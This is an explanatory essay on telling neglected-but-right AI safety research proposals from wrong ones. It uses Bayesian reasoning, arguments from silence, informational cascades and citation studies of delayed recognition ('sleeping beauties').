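# Telling neglected-but-right ideas from neglected-and-wrong ones in AI safety research

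## What counts as a neglected idea, and as a right one

Alignment research, a part of AI safety, is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their designers or users intend, and on checking that they do. An outsider can contribute with little more than an argument and somewhere to post it, and many people try. Most of their proposals get no reply and probably deserve none, but a few may be very valuable. Funding a bad proposal wastes money and some researchers' time, while rejecting a good one may delay a useful method by years, and the funder will usually never learn of the mistake.

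Reading everything closely would reduce both errors, but nobody has the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away the investor Jaan Tallinn's money. Even after a first filter, evaluators faced over 200 applications with a nominal budget of 30 hours, or less than nine minutes each. Mowshowitz routinely spends more than the 30 hours and still felt short of time. AI probably adds to the load. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes the very high application numbers at UKRI, Britain's main public research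 funder, partly to AI help with writing and partly to tighter funding.

New ideas in AI safety go to many separate groups of readers. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, gave roughly $400 million through 226 grants in 2025. It usually finds grantees through its own research, so someone it doesn't know may have no way to submit a proposal. Smaller funds take applications from anyone, but they open and close over time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, closed in 2026, and a successor took over part of its work. AISI says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it now thinks a similar round is unlikely in 2026. Conference reviewers, safety teams at AI companies and the paid reviewers of the new Alignment Journal read some of the remaining work. Many ideas are posted on web forums such as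 LessWrong and the EA Forum, where the readers are volunteers.

Even a competent reader with enough time would have trouble judging whether many of these ideas are right. Some concern systems that do not exist yet, and a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, identifies one difficulty as the lack of ground truth, meaning answers that someone can check independently. A person can read a weaker system's transcript and see whether it misbehaved, but this check is not available when the system is smarter than its overseer.

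Much of the work is also conceptual. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they check whether an experiment is sound, a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they mostly have to rely on thinking about it, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly hopeful about judging it. But a forum post with a new argument about what goals a future system would acquire is conceptual, and a reader's rejection of that argument may be hardly more reliable than the author's belief in it.

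### Five things that "ignored" can mean

People who say that the field ignored an idea may have any of five situations in mind.

An idea may be neglected because it was *never seen*. In 2026 the organisers of a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call let AI reject half the applications before a human looked at them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash they promised to reassess them all (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026). In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complains that the forum gets 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them machine-written, which drown out the newcomers this reader would like to find. Specialisation can also hide ideas. On Lightcone Commons, where several funders share one pool of applications,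 evaluators may skip whatever lies outside their interests, and Mowshowitz intends to, so every evaluator could skip a sufficiently odd proposal.

An idea may instead be *seen and passed over*. Harms (2026), in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, read more than 100 applications to a small fund, judged about three quarters of them unpromising, and mostly replied with a promise to keep the application in mind. Applicants can't tell from such a reply what the reader thought. Sometimes the reader has no firm view. Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, argues in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grantmakers rarely know any one area deeply without years of experience in it, and so find it hard to build conviction about overlooked or "low status" ideas. A reader may also mistake a lack of preparation for a lack of importance. Trattner and LaRosa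 (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a study of news systems in a language with few speakers. Because the language has been poorly studied, the project has no dataset or agreed measures, so it loses to a study of English and the language remains poorly studied.

An idea that has been *answered and rejected* is different, because the author gets feedback they can use. Several people who won grants from Harms had sent in early versions, received a mild rejection, and come back with much better ideas.

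Other ideas have been *discussed but misread*. Corrigibility, the subject of Harms's fund, is roughly an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by people. Researchers have written about it for more than a decade, yet by Harms's account many still take it to mean shutting down on request, or having no choice but to obey. Whether an idea has been misread is often disputed. For example, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a design in which a machine learns what a person wants from what the person does. Its critics and defenders disagree about whether the main objection to it applies.

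Last, an idea can be *accepted but unfunded*. Scott Alexander's general grants round funded 42 of 654 applications, and he told the rejected applicants that many had great ideas that lost out for contingent reasons, such as too little money or too little time to evaluate them (*ACX Grants Results 2025*). Narrowly missing a grant can have lasting effects. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt of early-career applicants in the Netherlands who scored just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because the latter applied less often.

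An *unengaged* proposal is one that its author made public but that has had no substantive response, whether or not anyone read it. A *neglected* idea is one that gets less attention than it merits, judged by what people could have known at the time. Calling an idea neglected, unlike calling it unengaged, therefore makes a claim about its quality. An approach that few people work on may already get all the attention it merits. AE Studio, which funds and carries out work on what it calls neglected approaches, says that the field's talent and money concentrate on "a handful of consensus agendas". That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the approaches outside those agendas are neglected in this sense.

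### Three senses of "right"

An idea can be true, workable or worth having without being all three. For centuries people drained marshes to prevent malaria, which they blamed on bad air. The theory was false, but the method worked because it removed the places where mosquitoes breed. A theorem may correctly describe how an ideally rational machine would behave, yet give engineers nothing to build because no real machine meets its conditions. Other results are true and easy to obtain but don't matter much. Many of Harms's applicants wanted to test whether current language models could be caught behaving incorrigibly, a project Harms thought "both easy and not very interesting".

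A *right* idea is a true claim or a method that works, and it matters enough to be worth having. Whether a method matters is hard to judge in alignment research, because it may depend on what future systems are like.

An idea can be right even if nobody has had good reason to think so. In the fifth century BC, Democritus taught that matter consists of tiny particles moving in empty space. This was close to the truth, but no observation available then could have decided between it and rival theories, so a contemporary who ignored it made no obvious mistake. By the definition above, the idea was right but not neglected at the time. An idea can also be neglected but wrong, if it deserved a trial on the evidence of its day and never got one.

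This distinction has come up among safety researchers. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised colleagues who had taken risks on ambitious research that did not succeed, including work that others could see at the time would lead nowhere. Buck Shlegeris replied that he wished Braun had praised only research that was worth pursuing given what could be known beforehand. Shlegeris's standard is better for a funder, who has to choose before the outcome is known and can only be blamed for misjudging the evidence available then.

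### The ideas that history leaves out

An idea can be noticed or ignored, and right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The double helix was noticed and right, and biology textbooks teach it. Cold fusion was noticed and wrong. In 1989 two chemists announced nuclear fusion at room temperature, laboratories around the world tried to repeat it, and their failures are well documented. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity in peas was right but largely ignored until 1900, when botanists working on the same problem found it, and historians have told the story ever since. There is no standard example of an idea that was ignored and wrong.

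This is to be expected, because refuting a claim takes work, and few people will do it for a claim nobody believes. The author moves on, and historians have no later discovery to lead them back to the paper. Funders publish databases of the grants they made but mostly keep declined applications private. Braun planned a long list of safety research that had not panned out, but dropped it because he felt uncomfortable deciding whose work to include without an analysis that did not seem worth the time. LessWrong is a partial exception. Its moderators proposed, in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, to list the posts and comments they had rejected for quality, and such a list now exists. However, it records the moderators' verdicts, and nobody has gone through it to test the ideas.

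The gap matters because nearly all the stories we have about ignored ideas are then about ones that were right. A hundred cases like Mendel's would be consistent with one ignored idea in ten being right, or one in a million. To estimate the rate, one has to start with all the ignored ideas and count how many turn out to be right. Citation researchers take this approach with papers, and they find that few long-ignored papers ever attract attention. The record of ignored ideas that were right is also incomplete, because it contains only those that somebody eventually noticed.

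### Base rates, likelihood ratios and odds

The *base rate* is the share of ideas in a pool that are right, and it is the starting estimate of any one idea's chance of being right. A sign that an idea is right or wrong should change that estimate by an amount that depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often the sign appears with right ideas as with wrong ones.

The same arithmetic applies to the weather. Suppose that in some town it rains on one day in ten, and that dark clouds appear in the morning on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. The likelihood ratio of dark clouds is 80 ÷ 20 = 4. *Odds* express a chance as a comparison, here 1 rainy day to 9 dry ones, or 1:9. The rule for combining them is

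odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

which gives 4:9, or 4 chances in 13, about 31 per cent. Counting days leads to the same place. In 100 days, dark clouds precede 8 of the 10 rainy days and 18 of the 90 dry ones, so 8 cloudy mornings in 26 end in rain. The clouds are a fairly good sign, and rain is still less likely than not, because there were so many dry days to begin with.

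A second sign multiplies the odds again only to the extent that it adds new information. If a neighbour carries an umbrella because of those same clouds, the umbrella is no further evidence of rain.

Base rates also make it easy to misread agreement between judges. Harms asked the AI model Claude for a second opinion on 93 of the applications, and Claude's first verdict matched Harms's in 73 per cent of cases. A rock with "Not Promising" written on it, Harms remarked, would have agreed more often. The rock's likelihood ratio is 1, since its label is the same for good and bad applications alike. Claude's was between four and five, if one works it out roughly from Harms's figures: Claude saw promise in about 14 of every 25 applications that Harms had liked, and in about 9 of every 75 that Harms had not. So the less agreeable judge was the only informative one. (Both figures measure agreement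 with one reader's first impression, which may itself have been mistaken, and Claude could see some of Harms's replies to applicants.)

Suppose a funder holds 1,000 alignment proposals that nobody has engaged with, of which 10 are worth having. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple; nobody has measured the real share. AISI funded about 7 per cent of its applicants and Alexander about 6 per cent, but these rates can't be used to estimate it because they depend on budgets and on the judges' opinions. Some of the work that funders accept will come to nothing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, warns donors that most of its grants will return little or nothing. Funders also decline some good proposals, as Alexander told the applicants he turned down.

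In the invented pool, 10 of the 1,000 proposals are right, so the base rate is 1 per cent and the odds on any one proposal are 1:99. Suppose the funder has a *screen*, a quick test that decides which proposals get a closer look. Like the dark clouds, it is right 80 per cent of the time, passing 80 per cent of the right proposals and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The funder then has 206 proposals to read, 8 right and 198 wrong, and has lost 2 right ones, which are *missed ideas*, or false negatives. A proposal that passes has odds of 4:99, a chance of just under 4 per cent. Three such signs in total would raise its chance to about 39 per cent if each brought fresh information, but if all three came from the same source, like the umbrella and the clouds, the chance would stay just under 4 per cent.

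## What the absence of a response shows

Before reading any of the 1,000 proposals, the funder in the invented example knows only that nobody has responded to them. The funder might infer that the ideas are bad, because many clever people read the forums and one of them would have spoken up for a good idea. Philosophers and historians have worked out when this kind of reasoning is sound.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

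A football fan who worries that the club has sold its best player, and who has heard nothing about a sale, can reasonably conclude that the player is still there. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined such inferences in a 2010 book, *Relying on Others*, and in a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, quotes the description in the book, where a person rejects a claim, p, because "if p were true one would have heard about it by now". In steps, the argument is:

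1. If the claim were true, I would have heard about it by now.
2. I have not heard about it.
3. Therefore the claim is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether the first premise is true. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists five conditions from Goldberg. There must be a source that looks into such matters. It must cover them reliably enough that it would discover the fact and report it. Enough time must have passed for the report to arrive. The listener must have heard nothing, and must be someone whom a report would have reached.

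Unanswered alignment proposals often fail these conditions. Competent readers exist, but the EA Forum alone gets 15 to 20 new posts a day, so they may not see a particular one. A year may be long enough to try a method that needs an afternoon and a small model, but not to settle a claim about systems that do not exist yet. And if people discussed the proposal inside an AI company, a funder outside it would not have heard.

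An opinion piece in the Illinois Times recounts a conversation in which the writer told a friend that extreme global poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard. But the fall had received little news coverage, so the fact that he hadn't heard of it was poor evidence against it.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends the argument from facts to objections, which brings it closer to the case of a forum post that attacks a standard view. Levy argues that a layperson may dismiss an objection that experts have not answered if three conditions hold: experts would have addressed the objection if it deserved it, they would have changed their minds if it was strong enough, and news of the change would have reached the layperson. Levy accepts that the last condition fails for obscure subjects. If a video claimed that the Santorini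 volcano erupted around 2500 BC, about nine centuries earlier than archaeologists had thought, a viewer could not dismiss the claim this way, because the media might never report that experts had changed their minds. Most alignment proposals are at least as obscure. A specialist would be more likely to hear of a change, but still has to assume that other specialists came across the objection.

All these conditions concern how a community actually works, which the person relying on them may misjudge. As Levy concedes, someone who dismisses a good objection to bad science may have no way of telling, from their own point of view, that anything is wrong. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) describes the inference as a way of closing an argument with very little exchange between the parties. That is convenient for an evaluator with nine minutes per application, but it gives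 the author no chance to point out a mistake.

### Silence as a matter of degree

Historians have the same difficulty when an old source fails to mention something. The philosopher Timothy McGrew replaced the all-or-nothing premise with a probability, in a method that Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out and extends. If an event took place, historians today will have a particular author's report of it only if the author noticed the event, wrote it down, and the writing survived. So McGrew multiplies three chances:

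chance of a surviving report = chance of noticing × chance of recording, once noticed × chance of survival, once recorded

Suppose a historian starts with a 50 per cent chance that an event happened, and there would certainly be no report if it hadn't. If each of the three chances is 0.9, their product is about 0.73, so an event that happened would go unreported only 27 per cent of the time. Finding no report then makes the odds against the event 100:27, which raises the probability that it never happened from 50 to 79 per cent. If each chance is 0.67, the product is only 0.30, and finding no report raises that probability to 59 per cent.

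The argument is weaker still when it depends on a long chain of steps. Milstead's example comes from Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Cassels argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospel of John, because the later church historian Eusebius never reports that Papias referred to it. For such a reference to reach us, Papias had to notice the Gospel, mention it and leave a text that survived, and Eusebius had to do the same with Papias's reference. If each of these six steps had a probability of 0.95, the silence would raise a historian's confidence in Cassels's conclusion from 50 to 79 per cent. At 0.6 each, it would rise only to 51 per cent. A funder who waits for a newsletter to mention forum posts that impressed somebody is relying on a similar chain.

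Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the slogan that says otherwise. The same can be true of arguments. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows that under certain conditions, the lack of an argument for a claim counts against the claim. How much any silence counts depends on how likely someone was to speak.

### The arithmetic of an unanswered proposal

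McGrew's method needs one change before it can be applied to a forum post. An event that never happened usually leaves no report, but people do respond to wrong ideas, so the calculation must also include the response rate for wrong ideas.

Let *r* be the chance that a competent reader sees the idea, and *e* the chance that this reader, having seen it, responds in public. Silence can come about in two ways. Either no competent reader sees the idea, which has a chance of 1 − r, or one sees it and does not respond, which has a chance of r × (1 − e). Adding the two gives

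chance of silence = (1 − r) + r(1 − e) = 1 − r·e

The likelihood ratio of silence is this chance for right ideas divided by the same chance for wrong ones:

likelihood ratio = (1 − r × e for right ideas) ÷ (1 − r × e for wrong ideas)

Suppose competent readers respond to 80 per cent of the right ideas they see and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. (These figures are invented too.) Consider 10,000 newly posted proposals, of which 100, again 1 per cent, are right. We start with new proposals rather than the funder's pool because the funder's base rate of 1 per cent already describes proposals that met with silence, so using it here would count the silence twice.

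On a little-read forum, where r is 0.05, 96 of the 100 right proposals and 9,801 of the 9,900 wrong ones get no response. The likelihood ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.97, and 0.97 per cent of the unanswered proposals are right, compared with 1 per cent of all proposals. In a field where r is 0.9, 28 right proposals and 8,118 wrong ones go unanswered. The likelihood ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.34, and 0.34 per cent of the unanswered proposals are right.

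An unanswered proposal on the little-read forum is therefore very likely wrong, but only because most proposals there are wrong. The silence adds almost no evidence, so a proposal posted five minutes ago would be nearly as likely to be wrong. Even in a field where a competent reader sees everything, the ratio would not fall below 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8).

A right idea gets a response with probability 0.8 × r and a wrong one with probability 0.2 × r, so r cancels out and a response multiplies the odds that the idea is right by 4, however few people are reading. Competent replies are rare on an obscure forum, but getting one changes the odds far more than not getting one.

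### If readers answer errors, or keep quiet

The calculation assumed that experts mostly respond to good ideas. They may not, and the table shows what happens to a starting chance of 1 per cent under other assumptions.

| What competent readers do | e, right ideas | e, wrong ideas | Chance after silence, r = 0.05 | Chance after silence, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond mainly to good ideas | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
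| Respond to good ideas, dismiss all bad ones in private | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96% | 0.28% |
| Respond mainly to errors | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.03% | 2.9% |
| Respond to both equally | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1% | 1% |
| Seldom respond to anything in public | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.00% | 0.93% |

These assumptions hardly matter on the little-read forum. If readers there answered every right idea they saw and no wrong ones, the 1 per cent would fall only to 0.95 per cent. If they answered every wrong idea they saw and no right ones, it would rise only to 1.05 per cent.

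In a well-read field, people who agree with a post often have nothing to add, while people who spot a mistake want to correct it. Where readers behave this way, silence nearly triples an idea's chance of being right. For example, a proof becomes more credible when specialists have read it for a month without finding a gap. But this probably helps few unknown authors, because experts tend to correct errors that other people might believe, and people are less likely to believe an unknown author.

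If readers privately dismiss only wrong ideas, silence is slightly stronger evidence that an idea is wrong, as the table's second row shows. If they also dismiss right ideas by mistake, or keep their approval to themselves, e falls for right ideas and silence becomes much weaker evidence. Much of the judging in AI safety is private. For instance, an onlooker could not have told from the public record that Harms had read a particular application. Asking a specialist whether they read something and what they thought of it may therefore reveal more than months of watching for comments.

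Levy is responding to the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who holds that people have grounds to trust experts only if the experts address even poor objections. If experts did this, silence would not indicate an idea's quality. They would respond to right and wrong ideas alike, so the likelihood ratio would be 1, and an unanswered post would be one that no expert had seen. Readers would have to use the content of the replies to tell right ideas from wrong ones.

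### "They laughed at Galileo"

Some people whose ideas are rejected take ridicule as a sign that they are ahead of their time. They reason that people laughed at Galileo, and Galileo was right.

This confuses the share of right ideas that people laughed at with the share of laughed-at ideas that are right. Suppose people laugh at all 10 of the right proposals in the funder's pool and at only half of the 990 wrong ones, which is generous to the argument. They then laugh at 505 proposals, of which 10, or about 2 per cent, are right. For a ridiculed proposal to have even odds of being right, people would have to be 99 times as likely to laugh at a right idea as at a wrong one. Nothing in Galileo's story suggests that they are, because it concerns only one man who turned out to be right, and only in part. He also insisted that the Earth's motion causes the tides, which is false, and contemporaries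 objected to that as well.

Galileo is also a poor example of an author whom nobody answered. His telescope discoveries of 1610 made him famous, Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed them the following year, and the Inquisition tried him in 1633 for defending the Earth's motion in print. His case shows that rejection doesn't prove an idea wrong, but it gives no reason to prefer rejected ideas to others.

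### Why the tenth refusal may add nothing

If ten competent readers, rather than one, read a proposal, judged it separately and said nothing, the ratio of 0.25 would apply ten times. The combined ratio would be about one in a million, enough to all but rule out a proposal that started at 1 per cent. People who say that "everyone has passed on this" often reason this way, but the multiplication is valid only if the readers did not influence one another.

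Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, explain how a long line of people can agree based on very little information. In an *informational cascade*, people who have seen what others did before them are best off copying it, whatever their own information suggests.

An example with ten funders shows how this comes about. They consider the same shortlisted proposal in turn, and each sees what the earlier funders decided but not why. Half of such proposals are worth funding, and each funder's own assessment is correct 80 per cent of the time.

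The first funder dislikes the proposal and declines, which lowers the odds that it is good from 1:1 to 1:4. If the second funder likes it, the two readings cancel out and the odds are even again, in which case we assume the funder follows their own reading. So when the second funder also declines, everyone can tell that this reading was unfavourable too, and the odds drop to 1:16. Even if the third funder likes the proposal, that reading multiplies the odds by four to only 1:4, so the third funder declines anyway. The fourth funder knows that the third would have declined either way, so they learn nothing from the refusal and are in the same position as the third. After the tenth refusal the odds are still 1:16, because only the first two funders' readings affected their decisions.

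Each funder here makes the best decision available, but the group does worse than it could. With these numbers, about 6 per cent of good proposals end up in an unbroken run of refusals if the line of funders is long enough. If nine funders instead wrote down their opinions before conferring and then went with the majority, they would turn down only about 2 per cent of good proposals.

The third funder's favourable opinion never becomes public, so later funders cannot use it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, calls this "complete blockage of learning". But a cascade that rests on two readings is also fragile, a point stressed in the 1992 paper. One published trial, with a result 20 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, would raise the odds from 1:16 to 20:16, and the next funder might well say yes.

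A forum post with no comments does not fit this model well, because readers can't see who else read it and moved on. Ten experts may have found nothing in it, or none may have opened it. Forums also usually rank posts by votes and age, so a post that gets no votes in its first days drops out of sight, and few competent readers will come across it later. A year of silence is then hardly more evidence than the first week, even though Goldberg's condition about time might seem to be met many times over.

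A grant application that several funders have turned down is in a worse position, because somebody probably read it. Suppose a competent adviser is as accurate as the funder's screen, recommending 80 per cent of right proposals and 20 per cent of wrong ones. A refusal based on that advice has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Five refusals based on independent opinions would lower an application's odds of being right from 1:99 to roughly 1:100,000. If all five funders relied on the same adviser, the refusals reflect one opinion, and the odds fall only to 1:396. If they relied on two advisers, the odds fall to 1:1,584.

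Sharing advisers differs from a cascade because nobody has set aside their own reading, but a cascade can add to the problem if an adviser already knows that other funders have declined. Some refusals also reflect a lack of money, and a funder can learn almost nothing about quality from them. The applicant receives five rejections in each case. A sixth funder who wants to know how much those rejections reveal about quality can ask the other five who read the application and what each reader had already heard about it.

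## How often ignored papers are later recognised

Nobody has tracked a large set of ignored alignment proposals to see how many turn out to be valuable, but citation researchers have done something similar for journal papers. With databases of which papers cite which, they can take the papers from any past year, pick out those that hardly anyone cited at first, and count how many drew attention later. They call a long period of few citations followed by many *delayed recognition*.

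### Famous papers that started slowly

In 1970 Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, wrote a note asking whether a citation index would have saved Mendel's work from neglect. He first used the term "delayed recognition" in an essay ten years later, according to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025).

Garfield (1990), in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy*, searched the 750 most-cited papers in the index for those with no more than ten citations a year at age 10 and at least ten times as many at age 20. About 20 papers, or just under 3 per cent, met both criteria.

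This is the share of famous papers that started slowly, whereas a funder needs to know what share of slow starters become famous. The test also counts some papers as ignored even though they were cited fairly often. Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on adrenaline receptors, one of the 20, averaged eight citations a year in its first decade.

In *Better late than never?* (2003), Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs tracked citations until 2000 for about 450,000 papers that the index listed for 1980. They found 60 papers that had at most one citation in the first three years but went on to collect at least 50, and at least ten times the average for their journal. When they instead allowed at most two citations in the first five years, they found 16.

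*The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) gives the 60 papers recognised late as 1.3 in every 10,000. That rate is out of all papers published in 1980, including those cited promptly. About 60 per cent had been cited by the end of 1982, which leaves roughly 180,000 uncited. Among those, the rate of later recognition was at most about 1 in 3,000, which is a little higher but still very low.

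They also concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. But they judged significance by citations, so an important paper that nobody ever cited could not have counted against this conclusion.

In the same data, a lack of early citations strongly predicts a lack of later ones. By 2000, 25 per cent of all the 1980 papers had more than 15 citations, compared with 0.3 per cent of those that had none in their first five years. The odds of passing 15 citations fall from 1:3 to about 1:330, a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.009. By comparison, the invented figures used earlier gave a ratio of 0.97 for silence on a little-read forum.

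Part of this effect comes from the measure itself, because early citations count towards the 15 and a paper first cited late has fewer years left to collect them. Even after Glänzel and colleagues adjusted for the remaining years, papers first cited six years after publication averaged only 14 per cent as many citations a year as papers cited immediately. The slow papers weren't necessarily worse. Researchers find much of what they read in other people's reference lists, so a paper that misses its first few citations may miss later ones for that reason alone.

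### How often van Raan found an awakening

The citation researcher Anthony van Raan evaluated research at Leiden University, where scientists sometimes said their uncited papers were ahead of their time. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) called this the "Mendel syndrome" and set out to measure how often such claims come true. The paper also gave papers with delayed recognition their popular name, *sleeping beauties*. The *awakening* is the rise in citations, and the *prince* is the paper whose citation sets off the rise.

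Van Raan looked for papers published from 1980 onwards that were ignored for years and then widely cited. About a million papers came out in 1988. Of those that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years, 41 received 21 to 30 citations in the next four years, and seven received more. In the whole study, only one paper had no citations for ten years and then more than 60 in the next four. It was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski independently came across the phenomenon it described. A colleague then remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

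Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, used four variables to define a sleeping beauty:

- the length of the sleep, in years after publication;
- its depth, meaning the highest average number of citations a year that still counts as sleep;
- the length of the awakening period, in which later citations are counted;
- the intensity of the awakening, meaning the lowest average number of citations a year that counts as waking.

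The share of ignored papers that are later recognised depends, often heavily, on how "ignored" and "recognised" are defined. Excluding self-citations, 52 of 989,205 physics papers that had no citations for five years averaged at least five a year over the next two, or about 1 in 19,000. Of the 555,276 that had none for ten years, only three did so.

Two years is a short window for measuring recognition, since citations to some papers are still rising when it ends. In another version, van Raan counted papers that received at most one citation a year for ten years and then averaged at least five a year over the next ten. These criteria matched 389 of 1,035,533 papers in physics, 265 of 1,168,181 in chemistry, and 367 of 1,155,532 in engineering and computer science, the group closest to alignment research.

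The highest rate comes from medicine. *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) covers papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged at most one citation a year in their first five years. About one in a thousand of these averaged at least five a year over the next five years (5,247 did and 4,281,407 did not).

| Field | Citations at first | Citations later | Papers with a slow start | Later recognised | Rate |
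|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | None for 10 years | At least 5 a year for 2 years | 555,276 | 3 | 1 in 185,000 |
| Physics | None for 5 years | At least 5 a year for 2 years | 989,205 | 52 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Chemistry | At most 1 a year for 10 years | At least 5 a year for 10 years | 1,168,181 | 265 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Engineering and computer science | At most 1 a year for 10 years | At least 5 a year for 10 years | 1,155,532 | 367 | 1 in 3,100 |
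| Physics | At most 1 a year for 10 years | At least 5 a year for 10 years | 1,035,533 | 389 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Medicine | At most 1 a year for 5 years | At least 5 a year for 5 years | 4,286,654 | 5,247 | 1 in 820 |

The rates in the table differ by a factor of more than 200, and the three physics rows show how much of this comes from the definitions. The rate also depends on how much recognition is required. Only 41 of the 389 physics papers would qualify if they had to average ten citations a year after waking, and only seven would if they had to average 20.

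Physicists published about 3.5 million papers between 1980 and 2007, and more than a quarter of them (989,205) had no citations in their first five years. Almost none of those uncited papers will become well known.

The longer a paper is ignored, the less likely it is to be recognised later. Among medical papers from 1998 to 2002, 1,568 were recognised after being ignored for five years and 194 after ten, about an eighth as many. Van Raan and Winnink estimate that the chance of recognition falls by about a factor of ten when the period of neglect doubles.

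Some of the medical awakenings are mild. A paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 9, 10 and 15 meets the definition, although it was doing well by its seventh year and few people would call it neglected. Still, 57 per cent of the medical papers from 2000 that awoke after five years ended up among the most-cited tenth of that year's medical papers.

Luck could account for some of the milder cases. Citations arrive irregularly, so among millions of papers a few will happen to have a quiet spell followed by a busy one. *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* (Burrell, 2005) tested this with a standard random model of citation, which produced moderate late rises in citations but not extreme ones. Burrell conceded that the model was designed for small, uniform sets of papers and that this use went far beyond that purpose. Even so, a modest late rise is weak evidence that the first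 readers missed something.

### The beauty coefficient

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A paper with 4.9 citations a year after its sleep is hardly different from one with 5.0. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by giving every paper a score, the *beauty coefficient* or B. It compares the paper's actual citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year:

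B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) ÷ max(1, cₜ)

ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t ÷ m

Here

- t is the paper's age in years, and m is its age in the year when it gets the most citations;
- cₜ is the number of citations it gets at age t, so c₀ is the number in its first year and cₘ the number in its best;
- ℓₜ is the height of the straight line at age t, or how many citations the paper would have had if they had risen steadily to the peak;
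- ℓₜ − cₜ is how far the paper falls short of that line;
- max(1, cₜ) is the larger of 1 and cₜ. Dividing by it makes a shortfall count for less in years when the paper had several citations, and using at least 1 avoids dividing by zero.

Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 8 and ten in year 9. The line rises from 0 to 10 over nine years, so its height in year t is 10t ÷ 9. Before the peak, the shortfall is the full height of the line and the divisor is 1. In year 9 the line and the citations meet, so that year adds nothing. The total is

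B = (10 ÷ 9) × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 8) = (10 ÷ 9) × 36 = 40

If the paper had received two citations in each of years 1 to 8, B would be 12, because each shortfall is smaller and the divisor is 2. If it had received 100 citations in year 9 instead of ten, after eight years with none, B would be 400. A paper whose citations grow steadily along the line scores 0, and one that gets most of its citations early can score below 0.

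The formula also dates the awakening to the year when the paper's citations are furthest from the line. In the example this is year 8, just before the burst.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers in the sciences and social sciences, published between 1900 and 2011. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, with an awakening in 2002. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which questions whether quantum mechanics is complete, ranked fourteenth, with an awakening in 1994. Higher scores were steadily rarer, with no clear cutoff between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties.

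Two simple models failed to reproduce these scores. The first randomly swapped citations between papers from physics journals, keeping each paper's total number of citations and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest B it produced was 30, while one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. In the second model, each new paper was more likely to cite papers that already had many citations. It also produced a much narrower range of scores than the real one. Extreme sleeping beauties therefore need an explanation other than chance or the tendency of highly cited papers to attract more citations, which agrees with Burrell's result.

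When a neglected paper is later recognised, it is often partly because researchers in another discipline have found a use for it. About 80 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships in a karate club went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. It became well known after the physicists Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used its data to test a method for finding groups in networks.

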